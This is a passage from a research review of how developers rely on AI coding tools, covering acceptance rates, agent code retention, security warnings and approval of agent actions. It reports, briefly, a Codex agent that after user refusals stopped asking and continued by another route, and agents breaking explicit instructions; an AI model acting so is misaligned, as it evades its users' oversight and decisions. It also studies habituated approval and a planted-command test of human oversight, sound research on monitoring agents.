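| Accepted it, then deleted it | 7,436 | 12.0% |

Sahoo and colleagues combine the second and third rows into a "strong acceptance rate" of 49.1%. They exclude suggestions where the user changed the module, the component that carries out the task, because the rest of the code depends on it. Users deleted nearly a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that users may have found the grey preview text hard to read or been trying out different requests.

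They credit the high rate to a model trained specially for Ansible. The way people used the tool probably helped too. Copilot made suggestions whenever a developer paused, whether or not the developer wanted one, whereas a Lightspeed user first described a task in plain English and pressed Enter. The figures also cover only the 3,910 of the 10,696 people who tried the service who used it on more than one day, and who presumably came back because they found it useful.

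About 74% of accepted Lightspeed suggestions passed the "strong" test, and 76% of accepted Copilot suggestions were mostly unchanged after ten minutes. Lightspeed's test allows more editing and compares text differently. Still, because the two rates are similar, most of the gap between 27% and 65.9% seems to arise when developers decide whether to insert the code.

Acceptance also varies by programming language within a single tool. Sahoo and colleagues list Copilot's rates as 31.4% for JavaScript, 30.8% for Python and 26.3% for TypeScript. A developer who moves from Python to TypeScript may therefore accept fewer suggestions without trusting Copilot any less. Ziegler and colleagues found that users in the United States accepted a slightly higher share of suggestions at weekends (23.5%) than during working hours (21.2%), mainly because different people were coding at those times.

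### What predicts whether a developer will accept?

Completion tools interrupt people, so several research groups have tried to predict which suggestions developers will reject so that the tools can avoid showing them. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. The two most useful predictors were the version of the editing software and the share of suggestions the developer had accepted in the previous week. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the code before it made no significant difference.

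The version number is a proxy for the version of the language model, which the company kept confidential. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions. The company attributes this to programming libraries having changed while the model still reflected older code.

Jiang and colleagues' predictor was right 97.3% of the time, but their other figures imply that developers accepted only about a tenth of the suggestions in the test, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where guessing would score 50%, the predictor scored 92.2%.

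Jiang and colleagues measured only simple features of each suggestion, not whether it was correct, so their results don't show that the code itself hardly matters. Richer information about the code helps predict acceptance. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used logs from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft. Their predictor used the text of the suggestion and the model's confidence in it. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it scored the accepted one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 63% when it had no information about the suggestions.

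Whether a developer accepts a suggestion also depends on what she is doing when it appears, which ordinary logs don't record. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own coding sessions and label what they had been doing. The programmers accepted 80% of the suggestions that appeared while they were checking the suggestion, but only 12% of those that appeared while they were thinking about what to write next. Individual acceptance rates ranged from 14% to 61%. The labels are partly circular, because a programmer who ignored a suggestion was unlikely to say she had been checking it. Even so, a suggestion's timing can determine whether a developer accepts it, whatever she thinks of the tool.

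### Raising the rate by showing less

Acceptance depends partly on timing, so a company can raise a tool's acceptance rate without improving the code it suggests. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter that blocked suggestions when developers seemed unlikely to accept them. The filter used signals such as typing speed and recent acceptances, not the code itself. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2% with the same language model.

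Only nine people used the tool regularly, and the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning developers to groups at random. The filter blocked 35% of requests. If it had blocked only suggestions developers would have rejected, and they had otherwise behaved as before, the acceptance rate would have reached about 28%. The rest of the increase must have come from developers accepting suggestions more often, perhaps because they had fewer interruptions, had grown used to the tool or were working on different tasks.

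JetBrains, which makes programming editors, ran randomised tests of a similar filter. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that it raised acceptance rates by 33% to 48% in relative terms, depending on the language, so a rate of 30% would rise to between 40% and 44%. Over the same period, the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. The fall was not statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group, but the same pattern appeared in all three languages and in tests on past data.

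Simple arithmetic shows how the two can move in opposite directions. In their 2023 paper, Mozannar and colleagues calculated that Copilot could have hidden 52.9% of its suggestions, of which developers would have rejected 91.3%. Out of 1,000 suggestions, developers originally accepted 225. The filter would hide 529, including 46 that they would have accepted, and leave 179 acceptances out of 471. The acceptance rate rises from 22.5% to 38% while developers lose a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. (The paper gives 45.6% for the new rate and warns that this is probably too high. Its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.)

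A developer might still prefer the filtered tool, since she would avoid 483 interruptions. But a higher acceptance rate wouldn't mean that she trusted its code more.

### Why maximising acceptance favours short suggestions

If a company trains or selects a tool to maximise acceptance, it may end up with shorter and less useful suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of Copilot cutting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other. If developers accepted 27 of 100 suggestions before the change, they would now accept both halves of those 27, which makes 54 acceptances, and still reject the first half of the other 73. The acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 43%, but developers would receive the same code and have to press the key twice as often.

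Short suggestions are also more likely to be entirely correct. If each line independently has a 90% chance of being right, a seven-line suggestion has only a 48% chance of containing no mistakes. Offering only the first line would therefore be the best way to maximize a tool's acceptance rate.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper with 164 short Python problems. They trained a model on Copilot's logs to predict acceptance, then used it to score correct solutions cut off at every possible point. When the model was given the first line of the solution, the version with the highest score ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, that version was only the first word or symbol. The full solution would have been the ideal choice, since every version was correct as far as it went.

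The model showed no preference for short versions when it had only a description of the problem and no code to start from. The experiment is also limited because the model learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been mostly short. Developers will accept longer code when they have asked for it, as they did with Lightspeed's six-line suggestions. The risk applies mainly to choosing between long and short suggestions for the same developer at the same moment.

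A target based on acceptance also omits the help developers get from suggestions they reject. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, mention a developer who can't quite remember the name of a function. A suggestion with the right function but the wrong arguments may remind her of it, and she then types the line herself. To allow for this, they trained their filter to show suggestions that developers had specifically requested, even if the developers then rejected them.

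### What an edit can mean

A developer may edit a completion to correct an error, to suit her taste, or because her plan has changed. If she decides to calculate the nights in the database, for example, she may delete the whole hotel function even if it works.

Sahoo and colleagues examined 1,710 accepted suggestions in which users changed the name of the Ansible module. In 20% of them, the user only shortened the name, for example from `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`, which refers to the same module. In at least 12%, the user reorganised the task, often keeping the suggested code as part of a larger structure. About 40% involved modules that are often interchangeable. Roughly a third remained unexplained, and some suggestions fell into more than one group.

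The strong acceptance rate is stricter than ordinary acceptance and counts all of these as rejections. It therefore misclassifies some correct suggestions as failures, such as the shortened names, where the tool had picked the right module.

Edits also show that some developers accept first and check later. In the 2022 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers later edited 18% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting, but 53% of those they had accepted intending to check afterwards. Some accepted a suggestion to see the code in colour instead of grey. Others were receiving a block of code one line at a time, and accepted the early lines because they couldn't judge them until they had seen the rest.

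Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommend counting the suggestions that survive for a set time, such as ten minutes. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, counting this way would lower the average developer's rate from 26% of suggestions shown to 20% if suggestions with small edits count, or 12% if only unchanged ones do.

Survival filters out code developers inserted only to read, but not bugs they overlook. If nobody spots the `+ 1` in the hotel function, the line still counts as unchanged after ten minutes.

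## How much agent-written code do developers commit, merge and keep?

Acceptance rates seldom apply to coding agents, so researchers measure how much of an agent's code developers commit, merge and later leave unchanged. In the most detailed data so far, developers committed about three fifths of the lines agents wrote. Once merged, agent-written code seems to last about as long as human-written code or slightly longer, but this result depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

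### How researchers tell who wrote the code

Ordinary commits don't show whether a person or an agent wrote each line, so researchers rely on four other kinds of evidence, each of which leads them to attribute some code to the wrong author.

Session logs are the most detailed source of evidence on this question. Baumann and colleagues built the SWE-chat dataset from public projects whose developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits. They replayed each agent's edits in order, marked every line the agent had added, and checked which of those lines appeared in the commit. The method can fail if the developer and the agent change the same file at the same time. Code from a tool that Entire doesn't record, such as a function copied from a chat window, counts as the developer's own.

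Other researchers look for marks in the commits themselves. Claude Code, for example, adds a "Co-authored-by" line with its name by default. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared each commit's author name, email address and signature with those of known agents. Such a mark covers the whole commit, so it also credits the agent with any lines the developer typed. If the developer removes the mark, all of the agent's work in that commit counts as human.

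Pull requests carry similar clues. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) used AIDev, a dataset that identifies agents' pull requests by the branch name, the account that opened the request, or a co-author line. They had earlier audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9%, sometimes with a person, but 6.2% were human work. They also checked a sample of the supposedly human pull requests. An estimated 5.5% showed signs of AI that the dataset had missed, and 21.0% came from simpler bots, such as programs that update dependencies.

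The fourth method is to ask developers, which can cover code that leaves no trace in the project's history. But DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) acknowledges that developers may underestimate the share of AI-written code if agents work without supervision, and may overestimate it if their employer treats AI use as a sign of good performance. DX sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams.

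Marks and metadata probably undercount AI code, because help from a chat window or a completion tool leaves no sign in a commit. The "human" code in these comparisons therefore includes some AI code. Xia and Miller point out that this may make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Estimates of the AI-written share

In October 2025, developers surveyed for Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) estimated that AI wrote 42% of their code. DX asks developers a similar question about their merged code, and the figure for the last quarter of 2025 was 22%. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) reports that this share rose to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, based on answers from more than 500 organisations.

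Part of the 20-point gap may arise because DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* counts only code that developers merged without major rewrites. A developer who asks for a function and then rewrites most of it might count it in the other survey but not in DX's. The samples also differ, since DX's respondents work for organisations that use its software.

| Source | Period | AI-written share | Evidence |
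|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | October 2025 | 42% of code | Developers' estimates |
| Reock | Last quarter of 2025 | 22% of merged code | Developers' estimates |
| Reock | First quarter of 2026 | 27.4% of merged code | Developers' estimates |
| DX | Second quarter of 2026, preliminary | 51.9% of code | Developers' estimates |
| Baumann and colleagues | January to September 2026 | 55.3% of committed lines | Session logs |
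| Xia and Miller | May 2025 to May 2026 | 7.5% of commits | Marks in commits |

The last figure comes from dividing two of Xia and Miller's averages. On average, their projects had about 2,270 commits over the year, 170 of which carried an agent's mark. They chose projects where agents were regularly active, so a lack of agents doesn't explain the low share. The share is probably low because their data come from an earlier period, some AI code was unmarked, and they counted every commit in a project, while Baumann and colleagues studied only work done with an agent's help.

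DX's figure clearly rose between the first and second quarters of 2026, but the size of the jump is uncertain. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* gives a final figure of 52.7% for the second quarter. That is almost double the 27.4% that DX published in April for the first quarter, but the report now gives 34% for that quarter and doesn't explain the change. DX attributes the rise to newer models, command-line tools, practice and employers' mandates.

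The share of lines that AI writes also differs from the share of work it does. DX interprets its figure as the share of work that developers hand to AI, because it assumes that people remember how often they ask for help better than how many lines they get. In its data, the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year. Suppose an agent writes 72 lines for each job that a developer would do in 44. If she gives it half of her jobs, it will write 62% of her lines, so her reliance will look greater when measured in lines than in tasks.

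### What happens to an agent's code before the commit

SWE-chat follows agents' code most closely, but covers a narrow group of people. It holds almost 18,000 sessions, all by volunteers, from more than 700 public projects, and contains no private company code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and 16% came from the project that develops Entire.

Few sessions are close to the 55.3% average. In 41.1% of them, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call "vibe coding". Both the agent and the developer contributed in 33.9%, and the developer wrote all the code in 25.0%. Developers in those last sessions still used the agent, for example to explain existing code, find a bug or manage versions. They may have relied heavily on its explanations, but a line count doesn't measure that. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the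 committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, although the mix of projects also changed as the dataset grew.

Baumann and colleagues then traced what happened to every line the agents wrote, excluding sessions where developers wrote all the code. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the figures they reported.

| Fate of the agent's lines | All sessions | Written together | Written almost wholly by the agent |
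|---|---|---|---|
| Developer committed them | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Developer left them out | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Agent replaced them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Developer rewrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

Developers seldom rewrote an agent's code by hand. They mostly kept it, discarded it or told the agent to try again, since agents usually replaced their own code when developers complained. Edit distance, a useful measure for studying completions, would therefore miss most corrections in these sessions.

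The 59.4% isn't comparable with an acceptance rate because it counts lines the agent later replaced as not kept. Suppose an agent writes a 50-line function, the developer asks for a simpler version, and she commits the 30-line replacement. Only 30 of the 80 lines count as kept, even though she accepted all of the final version. Baumann and colleagues also calculate a rate that excludes lines the agent itself replaced, and it is 65.4%.

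The true share is probably lower than 59.4%. If a developer gives up on a session and commits nothing, Entire doesn't publish the log, so some of the worst failures are missing. Code that a developer moves to another file and adapts can count as deleted, which would make the figure too low, but this error seems small. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 had not reappeared in any form.

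In the first release of the data, in April 2026, developers had committed 44.3% of agents' lines. By September, the figure had risen to 59.4%. Over the same period, the number of projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the rise could reflect a different mix of developers and tools, better agents, or both.

### Pushback and interruptions

In sessions where agents wrote almost all the code, developers may have kept more of it because they checked it less. Baumann and colleagues' data offers some evidence on this. In 45.7% of turns in Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. A turn is one request and the agent's response. In another 4.5% of turns, they interrupted the agent before it had finished. One developer asked for a change to a README file, the page that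 introduces a project, and stopped the agent when it began installing software instead.

Developers pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when it didn't, so those who let agents do the writing were still supervising them in some way. But developers can push back without reading the code. A developer who reports that a button still doesn't work has tested the program but may never have opened the file. She could push back as often as someone who reads the code carefully and still miss faults that don't show on the screen.

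The 45.7% is approximate because a language model labelled the messages. On 100 test messages, it agreed with human judges 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback. The count of interruptions is more certain because the logs record them directly. Developers were especially likely to interrupt when an agent had just presented its plan. The command that ends the planning stage made up 0.1% of agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Some developers evidently found it easier to judge a plan than to wait for the code. Agents stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

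### Security findings

Security flaws are a good test of how closely developers check code, because a program can work correctly and still be unsafe. Baumann and colleagues used Semgrep, which searches source code for risky patterns without running it, to scan each project before and after every commit.

| Who wrote the commit | New findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|
| Developer only | 0.12 |
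| Developer and agent | 0.15 |
| Agent almost wholly | 0.47 |

Semgrep reported about 3.8 times as many new findings per line in commits written almost wholly by agents as in those written by developers alone, roughly one per 2,100 lines compared with one per 8,300. These findings are warnings, and not all of them are real vulnerabilities. A third came from a single rule about automated workflows that load an outside component by a version label, which the component's owner could later point to different code. That weakness is real but less urgent than a flaw that lets strangers log in.

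The size of the gap is also doubtful because the three groups of commits seem to differ greatly in size. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, barely above the rate for developers alone, so commits written by agents must have made up only a few per cent of the lines. The developers' commits may have included large files in which Semgrep finds little to flag, such as data, which would lower their rate. If the 55.3% average was calculated from the same commits, it must weight small and large sessions equally, and agents' share of the total lines must have been much lower.

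Xia and Miller used the same tool but allowed for differences between projects and counted only changed lines of source code. Agents' commits had 1.14 times as many warnings per line as human ones, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious kind. Both studies found more warnings in agents' code, but Xia and Miller's smaller ratios are the better estimate of the difference. Developers committed the code that triggered these warnings, but neither study shows whether they had seen the problems or decided that they didn't matter.

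### How long merged code lasts

Researchers measure how long merged code lasts with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. A line's lifetime runs from when a developer merges it until a later commit changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when the study ends, so researchers know only their minimum lifetime.

A survival curve shows the share of lines still unchanged at each age, and it can include these unfinished histories. Suppose a project merges 100 lines and developers change 10 in the first month, leaving 90%. Of the remaining 90, 40 are too new for the study to cover their second month. Developers change 5 of the other 50 in that month, so 90% of those survive it. The curve then stands at 90% of 90%, or 81%. Counting all 85 lines that nobody has changed yet would overstate how long the code lasts.

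A hazard ratio compares how quickly developers change agent-written and human-written lines. If they change 1 in 1,000 of the remaining human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means they change 0.8 in 1,000 of the remaining agent lines. A ratio below 1 means agent code lasts longer, and a ratio above 1 means developers change it sooner. The ratio comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes 1, the study hasn't established a difference.

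Xia and Miller followed the lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They found no clear difference in how long agent and human code lasted within the same project, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 and an interval from 0.85 to 1.45. Overall, 75.8% of agent lines were unchanged at the end of the study, compared with 65.6% of human lines. But agent lines were newer on average, so developers had had less time to change them, and the two groups were also spread differently across projects and file types.

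The reasons for the changes differed. Developers and agents fixing bugs changed agent lines at a rate 51% higher than human lines. The absolute gap was small, since bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines after 180 days. Commits that only changed formatting affected agent lines about half as often as human lines. These differences cancel out in the overall ratio, so code can need more bug fixes and still last as long.

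Xia and Miller also tested whether six features of a project were linked to a shorter life for its agent code. The clearest link was with the share of pull requests merged without review. For each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges, the hazard ratio for agent code was about 6% higher. Reviewers may catch faults that someone would otherwise have to repair later. But the six features together explained only 6% of the variation between projects, and a project that skips reviews may be careless in other ways too.

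### How measurement choices change the result

Other studies disagree about whether agent code outlasts human code. Popescu and colleagues found that human lines outlasted those of every agent they studied, while Kraishan found that developers changed some agents' code less often than human code. Rahman and colleagues suspected that differences in method explained the conflict. They ran 88 analyses of the same 854,139 lines, which 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 projects.

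They divided the agents into two groups. GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code work under varying degrees of human supervision, while Devin takes on whole tasks and submits the result by itself. Developers had merged all the code before August 2025, so the results describe older versions of these agents, but the measurement problems apply equally to new ones.

Following a line of code through later commits is difficult. Some researchers identify a line by its number, but adding a new line at the top of the file moves every line below it, so they all appear to have changed. After checking 299 lines by hand, Rahman and colleagues estimated that only 35.9% of the changes this method reports were real. A method that recognises lines after they move or their file is renamed was right 98.7% of the time.

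The choice of files can matter even more. Some pull requests contained code copied from other projects or generated by a program, and developers replace such code all at once. Nearly all of it was in human pull requests, most of it in one huge file. Human code seemed to change almost three times as fast as agent code when these files were included, but the difference shrank to about 10% without them.

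Devin's result also depended on how the researchers weighted the code. Its hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line had equal weight, which suggests that Devin's code lasts longer than human code. The ratio was 1.19 when every pull request had equal weight and 1.56 when every block of consecutive lines did, which suggests the opposite. A single pull request explains most of this difference. It contained 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's code in the study, and developers had changed only 4.8% of them. Without it, the ratio for lines would be 1.42.

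How much agent-written code developers appear to keep also depends on what counts as "changed". In one project, a commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic check, and 111 of those changes affected only names, values or formatting. A simple count of changed lines would classify all 128 as discarded, although the developer kept nearly everything the agent wrote.

The most important choice for the Devin result was how to calculate uncertainty. If a developer reorganises a folder and changes 1,000 lines in one commit, she has made one decision, but a calculation that treats the lines as independent counts it as 1,000 pieces of evidence. Clustering the errors by repository accounts for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. This widens the confidence interval for Devin's ratio of 0.90 from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89.

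Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code from all the projects in 22 ways, with these results:

| How the errors were calculated | Changed sooner than human code | No difference | Lasted longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line or block independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Clustered by pull request | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Clustered by repository | 3 | 18 | 1 |

To check whether 3 out of 22 was meaningful, the researchers randomly shuffled the "Devin" and "human" labels. The shuffled data produced at least as many "sooner" results about a third of the time, so the remaining three could easily be chance. When the researchers compared code only within the same projects, they found no difference in any of the 22 analyses. But only 31 projects contained both kinds of code, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than threefold, so this doesn't prove that Devin's code lasts as long as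 human code.

The results for the supervised agents were more stable. With errors clustered by repository, their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and for less time in one. Copilot accounted for most of this difference, as its lines changed about a third less often than human lines in the same projects. The other three agents showed no clear difference from humans, since their intervals all included 1.

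Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes is less certain because researchers have to infer the purpose of each change, usually from the commit message, and simple keyword searches can get it wrong. In the earlier study by Rahman and colleagues, a search for "auth", meant to find security work, could match the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. When they repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, agent code needed fewer corrections than human code if they classified changes by keyword (a ratio of 0.68) and more if they used language models (1.37). Neither result was statistically significant.

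The language models matched human judges' labels far more often than the keywords did, and 1.37 is close to the 1.49 that Xia and Miller found for corrections of all kinds. Their method, which combined rules with a language model, also matched human labels very well on a sample of 100 commits. Agent code probably needed somewhat more fixing in the projects they studied, but the evidence isn't strong enough to say exactly how much more.

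The studies also differ on who later changes agent-written code. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed it. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines, including close to half of the bug fixes. Their study runs to May 2026 and covers only projects that used agents regularly, which probably explains much of the difference. Where agents make the fixes, developers are relying on them to correct code as well as write it.

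### What retained code shows about reliance

The share of an agent's lines that are committed is direct evidence of how much of its work a developer uses, but it doesn't show whether the developer read the code first.

Survival after merging is weaker evidence, because a line can stay in a project without anyone deciding to keep it. It may stay because it works well, because nobody runs it, or because developers are afraid that changing it will break something. Reock reports that DX's measure of developers' confidence in making changes safely fell by 6.1% in the year to June 2026, even though they found code easier to understand. If that makes them more reluctant to change old code, it will survive longer, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that they are satisfied with it.

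A project's habits can also outweigh any effect of who wrote the code. In one project that Rahman and colleagues describe, developers changed 17.2% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93.2% of those written by humans. In another, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%. These rates are poor evidence of how much either team trusts its agents. The second project had only 30 agent-written lines, and one reorganisation could have replaced most of them. Rahman and colleagues also estimate that only about one in four changes fixes a defect, in both agent and human code.

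Bug fixes are the closest measure of over-reliance, but they show it only after someone finds the fault. If an agent had written the hotel function that counts one night too many, its faulty line would be recorded as committed, merged and retained until a guest complained about the bill and a developer fixed it. Xia and Miller's figure of 4.0% of agent lines changed by bug fixes leaves out every fault that nobody has found yet. It also includes some correct lines, because a developer repairing one line often has to change the lines around it.

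## What does approving an agent's actions show?

An approval shows that a developer let an agent go ahead, but not that she read the request or thought the action was right. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests to run commands and edit files, and many have turned off some or all of these requests. That may be reasonable, since most of what agents ask to do is probably harmless. But when paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, about six in seven approved it.

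### Permissions instead of suggestions

Acceptance rates are a poor measure for agents because an agent asks for permission to act instead of offering code to insert. In the manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to the company's documentation. Many of these actions, such as running a test or installing a package, produce no code.

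The settings also determine which actions need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within limits where the agent could act freely, and the other 720 would have required a person's approval in manual mode. An approval rate would therefore leave out most of what the agent did.

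Researchers therefore look at several kinds of behaviour. A developer who asks an agent to write the hotel booking function may first approve or reject its plan. She may then approve each edit and command, or switch approval off and let the agent run. She can interrupt it at any point. She relies on the agent most when she switches approval off, because she accepts steps that she hasn't seen and that the agent may not have chosen yet.

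Refusals are ambiguous too. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. The same person prefers to delete files by hand even when the agent has a good reason to delete them, so a refusal doesn't always mean the request was wrong.

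### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

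Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a developer can supervise an agent well without approving every action, as long as she can intervene when it matters.

The Decoder interpreted the same figures more sceptically, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let the agent finish about 91% of turns. A turn can also contain dozens of actions that a user in manual mode might have had to approve one by one.

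Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had already received enough help to continue alone.

Baumann and colleagues found that developers correct an agent after it has finished far more often than they interrupt it. The corrections often concern something other than faulty code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 episodes of developers pushing back in 20,574 logged sessions. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes and misread the developer's intention in 27%, but had written faulty code in only 18%. The logs don't capture developers who silently discard the agent's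 work or fix it by hand.

Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for its results. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users gradually changing the settings to suit themselves.

The mix of users probably matters as well. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. The published figures also don't show whether the same people auto-approve and interrupt. Some users might run the agent unwatched while others both approve its actions and interrupt it.

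### Monitoring or habit?

Developers may also stop reading requests because they have seen so many. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request again and again.

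The survey also supports Anthropic's interpretation, since 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and many developers may supervise some tasks closely and others hardly at all. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines, and that toolmakers shouldn't treat it as a sign of what users want.

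To tell whether experienced users are monitoring the agent or approving its actions out of habit, researchers would need to know which actions were wrong. Users who monitor well should interrupt mainly when the agent is making a mistake, and early enough to prevent damage. The share of harmful actions they stop should hold steady or rise with experience. If users are approving out of habit, that share should fall. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time and compare tasks with similar stakes, because a developer who turns approval off only for throwaway projects may be relying on the agent sensibly.

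Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff therefore relied on the agent more as it improved, as they should. But these averages don't show whether staff intervened in the sessions that went wrong.

The same problem arises in research on pull requests. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last tenth. Over a similar period, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1%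 in June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

Yu, Jia and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, mainly because comments became rarer as approvals rose. Better code would have the same effect, though, since reviewers would find less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of code quality over time and say they can't rule this out. A follow-up on the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case for habit. It found that the comments reviewers did write stayed about as long, varied and specific as before, whereas careless reviewers might write vaguer ones. However, the wording of comments can't show how carefully people read the code they approved without commenting.

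### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click reflexively. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

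As with acceptance rates, careful and careless users can have the same approval rate. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, one developer might reject those 10 and 20 harmless ones, while another rejects 30 harmless ones and approves all the dangerous ones. Both would approve 97% of the requests. A high approval rate also doesn't have to come from fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

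The 97% also leaves out actions that users have approved in advance. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any command that starts Python or a similar program. Since a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere, such a rule permits almost anything. The people who rely most heavily on the agent may contribute few or no approvals to the 97%.

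Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them, but this doesn't mean they should reject more commands. A plan covers a whole task and contains many choices that a developer might want to change. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a guide to Claude Code, the alternative to approving a plan is to keep planning and send feedback, so a "rejection" may come from someone who likes most of the plan and wants a small revision.

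Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and displays of file changes give users the most information, while the usual prompt shows only a one-line command. A developer may not be able to tell what that command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports it collects of agents mishandling files, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails.

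### The planted command

Anthropic's August post also describes an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and told them they were joining a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

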